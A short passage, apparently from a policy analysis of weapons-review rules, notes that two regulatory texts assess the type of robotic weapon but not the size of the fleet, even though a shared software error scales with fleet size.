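Under both texts, reviewers also assess a type of weapon, not the size of the fleet. An approval for ten robots would look much the same as one for 10,000, although a shared software error could do 1,000 times as much harm in the larger fleet. Reviewers could consider fleet size under the heading of potential consequences, but neither text requires them to ask for it.
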